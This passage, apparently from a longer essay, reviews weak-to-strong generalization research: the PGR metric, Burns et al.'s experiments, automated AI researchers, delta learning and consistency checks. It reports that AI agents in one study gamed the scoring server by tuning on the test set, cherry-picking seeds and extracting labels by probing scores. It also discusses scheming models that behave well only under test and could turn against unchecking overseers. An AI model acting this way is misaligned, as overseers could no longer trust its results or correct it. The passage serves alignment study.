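The ceiling is the accuracy the same strong model reaches when trained on ground truth. Suppose the overseer picks the better output in 60% of pairs and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. One that matches the overseer has a PGR of 0, and one with 55% accuracy has a PGR of −0.25.

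PGR doesn't show the size of the gap, and it becomes meaningless when the gap is tiny. In one test in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a student beat its overseer by only about 1.2 percentage points but had a PGR of 1,537.5%, because the ceiling was less than 0.1 points above the overseer. Researchers also need ground truth to calculate PGR, so every published figure comes from a stand-in for the real problem.

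### The first experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced both the measure and the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained small models on correct labels to serve as overseers, had these models label new examples, and trained larger models on those labels. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

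| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even across very wide gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest overseer and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest overseers, and up to 40% or more when the gap was small | Training models of intermediate size as stepping stones |
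| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the outputs, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

Reward modelling is the only one of these tasks in which the student learns pairwise comparisons, and it had the worst results. Recovering 10% of a ten-point gap raises accuracy by only one point. Why reward modelling did worse than the language benchmarks is an open question. One possible reason is that the "ground truth" for ChatGPT's comparisons was human choices, which are noisier than benchmark answers. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to models much more capable than people.

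The confidence loss works by partly replacing the overseer's label with the student's own verdict. Suppose the overseer gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, but the student leans towards false. The training target becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\times 0.8 + \alpha\times 0,$$

where $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students. The target is then 20%, so training reinforces the student's own answer. This helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

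### Methods found by automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much higher PGR on pairwise comparisons. The overseer was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Training pairs came from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, and the test added pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

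Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days. Each started from a different suggestion, ran its own experiments, and shared code and findings with the others. Their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works elsewhere. The agents could send predictions to the scoring server without limit, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. Some trained many copies of a student with different random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next. Others extracted correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated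 Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

For a better test, the researchers took two methods found on the chat task and used them on new datasets to judge solutions to mathematics and coding problems, adjusting only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human-tuned result. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments before any training, which were much weaker for code.

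Part of this test also measured easy-to-hard generalisation. The students trained on easy to medium coding problems and were tested on harder ones, and the mathematics test included problems from AIME, an American competition. But a student could do well on the harder problems without learning to recognise correct work. In the mathematics data, the agents found that the most common answer was usually right, so a student could ignore the overseer and choose that answer. On code, they grouped solutions by the model that seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that methods exploiting these patterns also did well on the harder problems, because the patterns held there too.

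One agent ran the programs against tests. This is a sensible way to check code, but it provides no evidence about learning from a weak overseer.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and comparisons of how helpful replies were. The method estimates how reliable each of the overseer's labels is, then corrects the doubtful ones using the student's own judgment. Anthropic describes this method as the most effective, but its PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment was not the highest. On Sonnet 4 it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise, so the large gain on small models has not yet been reproduced in production training. The researchers think the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model only for a one-word choice of A or B, and suspect that letting it reason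 first might work better.

### Making the verdict swap with the outputs

One of the automated researchers' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies on a requirement that needs no labels. If a judge prefers the first of two outputs, it should prefer the second when they change places. Let $p$ be the probability that the student gives to the first output being better, and $p'$ the probability it gives to the first position after the swap. The method rewards the student for a high average of

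$$\left(1 - |p - (1-p')|\right)\times|2p-1|.$$

The first factor is 1 when the two verdicts agree and falls as they diverge. The second is 0 for a student that is completely unsure and 1 for one that is certain.

| What the student does | $p$ | $p'$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the correct program | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Prefers whichever program comes first | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Has no opinion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
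| Prefers the tidier program, correct or not | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Prefers the incorrect program | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The requirement discourages guessing and favouring an output because of its position. But any firm, consistent rule gets a high score, even one that is always wrong, so something else has to determine which of these rules the student learns.

Training begins with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the student's internal activations as input. The probe is fitted to find a pattern that reverses when the two outputs swap places. The pattern alone doesn't show which end means "better", so the method chooses the end that matches the overseer's labels on most pairs. It then gives more weight to training pairs on which the probe and the overseer agree, before adjusting the student to raise the score above. The final verdict combines the verdicts of 16 students, each of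 which is given every pair in both orders.

So the method combines weak labels with consistency and doesn't learn without labels. The four methods that the human researchers tuned included one that does, but none of the four exceeded 0.23 on the chat task. Burns and colleagues had suggested several properties that researchers could check without ground truth, including consistency, being easy to elicit from the student, and being able to contradict the overseer. None of these properties guarantees a correct answer.

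### Training on the pairs an overseer is sure of

A simple way to approximate easy-to-hard training is to keep only the labels the overseer is most confident about. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Burns and colleagues kept the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class. This helped when the overseer was right only about 60% of the time, but stopped helping once its accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Afzali and colleagues found that students did best when trained on only the 30% of preference pairs a weak model was most confident about. They took their scores from another reward model, whereas Burns and colleagues checked answers against known labels, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

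As a compromise, one of the automated researchers' methods trained the model first on the more confident half of the labels and then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It had a PGR of 0.68.

An overseer can be confident and wrong, like the one who prefers date program A. These experiments also don't show how far a rule learned from easy pairs extends to harder ones. To find out, researchers would need to train only on easy pairs and report accuracy separately at several higher levels of difficulty.

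Ansh, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argues that developers could avoid relying on easy tasks. The fields in which people can judge good work aren't necessarily easier than other fields, because some have had more attention. For instance, designing secure cryptographic protocols might be about as hard as alignment research, but people have studied it for much longer and are better at judging it. Developers could supervise a model well on hard cryptography problems and hope that what it learns carries over to alignment research. The model would then have to generalise to a new subject instead of a new level of difficulty.

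Ansh offers this as an intuition and admits to knowing little about cryptography. It seems plausible for skills such as checking each step of an argument. But judging alignment research also requires knowing which evidence matters, which experience with protocols may not teach. Results from much more similar tasks are also a reason for caution.

### From one set of preferences to another

Le and colleagues tested whether students that learned from a weak overseer on one preference dataset could judge pairs from another dataset they had never seen. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The overseers had 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion.

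They also tried a remedy called representation anchoring. Ordinary training can change a model's internal representations so much that it loses features that would have been useful elsewhere. Anchoring adds a penalty for this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak labels}} + \lambda\, D.$$

Here $D$ is the average squared distance between the student's internal activations and those of a frozen copy of the original model, measured on the words of both outputs. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows the accuracy of students trained on HelpSteer3 minus that of their overseers, in percentage points.

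| Student and method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary training | +1.7 | +1.5 | +4.8 |
| Llama, anchored | +3.6 | +8.2 | +7.9 |
| Qwen, ordinary training | −3.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen, anchored | +0.3 | −2.6 | +4.7 |

Gains on the training dataset did not reliably predict gains on the others. For example, a Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data with the confidence loss gained slightly on that dataset but fell 0.5 points below its overseer on another. Anchoring usually helped, and was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. But the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 stayed below its overseer on Anthropic's helpfulness data no matter how strongly the researchers anchored it.

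With ordinary training, students were on average 1.0 point below the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on and 6.4 points below it on the others. The overseer's wrong labels accounted for only 1.15 of those 6.4 points, and the rest would have remained even if every training label had been correct. So better labels alone wouldn't make premise 4 true.

Some of the remaining shortfall may come from different criteria for helpfulness rather than a failure to generalise, since the datasets have different annotators, instructions and kinds of reply. A student that had learned one dataset's criterion perfectly would then still do badly on another. Le and colleagues say their experiment can't separate these causes.

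The overseer, too, may have to judge unfamiliar material. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained overseers on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than the overseer. Their remedy uses several overseers. The student first learns from examples on which all the overseers agree, then adjusts how much weight to give each overseer, and usually comes to give the most weight to the most accurate one. This works only if the overseers make different mistakes, and Kohli's nine judges mostly made the same ones.

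### Learning from the difference between two weak outputs

Standard losses for comparisons depend only on the difference between two scores, so they don't require the chosen output to be good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can therefore learn from pairs in which neither output is better than what it already writes. Imitating the chosen output would not improve the model, and could make it worse. But training the model to prefer the better output could improve its writing beyond the quality of either. If this is right, an overseer might be able to compare outputs they understand and use those comparisons to improve a model whose outputs they don't understand.

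Geng and colleagues began with a quality they could count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Before training, their 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

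The two controls in the bottom rows show that the direction of the difference caused the increase. But 81 headings is far more than anyone would want, and the model had begun to turn almost every word into a heading. The pairs showed only that three headings were better than two, and contained no information about how many would be too many.

In the next experiment, the paired answers differed in general quality. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion version, on 50,000 prompts. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it instead to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop when the preference was reversed again suggests that the gain came from the difference in quality.

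In a larger experiment, they started with the same 8-billion-parameter model that the Tülu 3 developers had used for preference training. They trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks, although the original recipe had used answers from much larger models and ratings by GPT-4o. As long as the preferred answers were not much worse than the student model's own, the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers mattered most. These results support the reasoning behind the pairs of large and small Qwen models used for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3.

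Geng and colleagues also prove, for a simple statistical classifier, that the difference between two weak teachers can point in the right direction even when each teacher alone would mislead the student. Intuitively, faults that both outputs share cancel out, just as an overseer's equal overrating of both does, but faults that differ between them remain. For example, if the better of two simple programs is usually tidier as well as more often correct, a student may learn to write programs that are much tidier but only slightly more often correct.

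None of these experiments had an overseer compare individual outputs on a task at the limit of the overseer's ability to judge. The larger model's answer was labeled as better because its answers were better on average. The benchmarks also tested ordinary abilities, many of which the student probably already had. Geng and colleagues leave to future work whether comparisons of human-level outputs could train a model that exceeds human ability.

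### Predicting the truth or predicting the overseer

The main objection to training on a weak overseer's labels is that the student may learn to predict what the overseer would say. Suppose an overseer labels thousands of pairs of programs, wrongly picking the tidier program in 15% of them and making random errors in another 5%. A student that always identifies the correct program agrees with 80% of the labels, while one that also reproduces the overseer's mistakes about tidy programs agrees with 95%. Training therefore favours the second student, and so does a test on fresh labels from the same overseer.

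Purely random errors wouldn't have this effect, because neither student could predict them. The confidence loss and similar methods are meant to give more weight to the student's own predictions.

Burns and colleagues found signs of imitation on every task. Students often agreed with their overseers at a rate higher than the overseers' accuracy, so the students must have copied some of the overseers' errors. When the overseer was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding the peak requires ground-truth labels.

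More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their overseers' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Students also did better when the overseer's errors were harder to imitate.

Small models are a poor substitute for people in this respect. Nothing in particular had prepared the larger models to predict a smaller model's errors, but language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and are good at predicting what people will say. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that human errors may be much easier for a future model to copy. They also note that their student models had probably been trained on material like the test questions, written by people who knew the answers. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, they used an old image classifier to train a newer vision model that had never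 been trained on classification labels, and the newer model still became much more accurate than the classifier.

A student can also make errors of its own. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, look for pairs on which the student is confidently wrong and the overseer is close to undecided. They call this "blind-spot deception", although their measure doesn't depend on intent to deceive. Across four training methods on two preference datasets, these errors were most strongly associated with variation in the student's scores. They suggest using this variation as an early warning, but it can't identify which confident verdicts are wrong.

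If the student agrees with the overseer's comparison of two new proofs, they may both be right, or the student may have copied the overseer's mistake. If it disagrees, it may have seen something the overseer missed or made its own error. Nobody can tell these cases apart without ground truth.

### The leap of faith

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike says that using this method on tasks nobody can evaluate is to some extent a "leap of faith on generalization", and that he isn't a fan of taking it. Developers might have plenty of evidence from other tasks, and could sometimes run an extremely expensive check. But he expects a model more capable than people to recognise when they are relying on it without checking, and that would be a natural moment for it to turn against them.

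Ansh raises a similar problem for the experiments. If researchers test a method in a field that resembles the one they care about but where they know the answers, a scheming model (one that deliberately works against its developers) could probably tell the two fields apart and behave well only in the test. Ansh proposes that one team alter a model so that it tries to defeat the method, while another team tries to make the method work anyway. This test may be too strict, since the first team could change the model's internals in ways that a real scheming model couldn't.

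Leike sees safer uses for weak-to-strong generalisation. Developers could train a model with the help of critique or debate, then use a reward model trained on weak labels as a separate check. They could also combine the methods by having people compare outputs with a model's help and training the strongest available model on those comparisons. Ansh suggests recording how confident each person is after seeing the critiques and training only on the confident choices. Both the combined method and Ansh's filtering would give the student better labels to start from, and it would not need to generalise as far.

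Such a reward model would have to stay accurate while a policy is trained against it. Leike calls this robustness to optimisation an important question his team hadn't yet studied, and Burns and colleagues didn't train any policies against their reward models. Le and colleagues used their anchored reward models to choose the best of four outputs, which improved the selection, but this applies far less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning.

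For catching false claims, Leike proposes many different consistency checks.

- A model's answer to a task should match what it gets by solving the parts separately and combining the results.
- Its behaviour should fit its own explanations and critiques.
- Its answers should agree when people ask the same question in different ways, especially if it can't carry information from one question to the next.
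- Its claims should match those of copies trained on human labels by weak-to-strong methods.
- Its claims should fit what researchers know about its internal workings.
- Its statements should obey the rules of logic and probability.
- Its behaviour should follow its own reading of any written principles it has been given.

In his view, a model that passes every check either tells the truth or is an extremely consistent liar. Each new check makes consistent lying harder, so developers would need enough checks that even their best models could not pass them all while lying.

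These checks should also catch some imitation of the overseer, because people contradict themselves and a student that copied their judgments closely would often do the same. But a student can be consistent and sincere and still be wrong. The Julian calendar, for example, makes every fourth year a leap year, and much of Europe used it for centuries without contradiction. A student that had learned this rule from its overseer would prefer date program A in either order and under any wording, and could explain why. It would fail only a check that used the modern calendar, which would have to come from a source other than the overseer.
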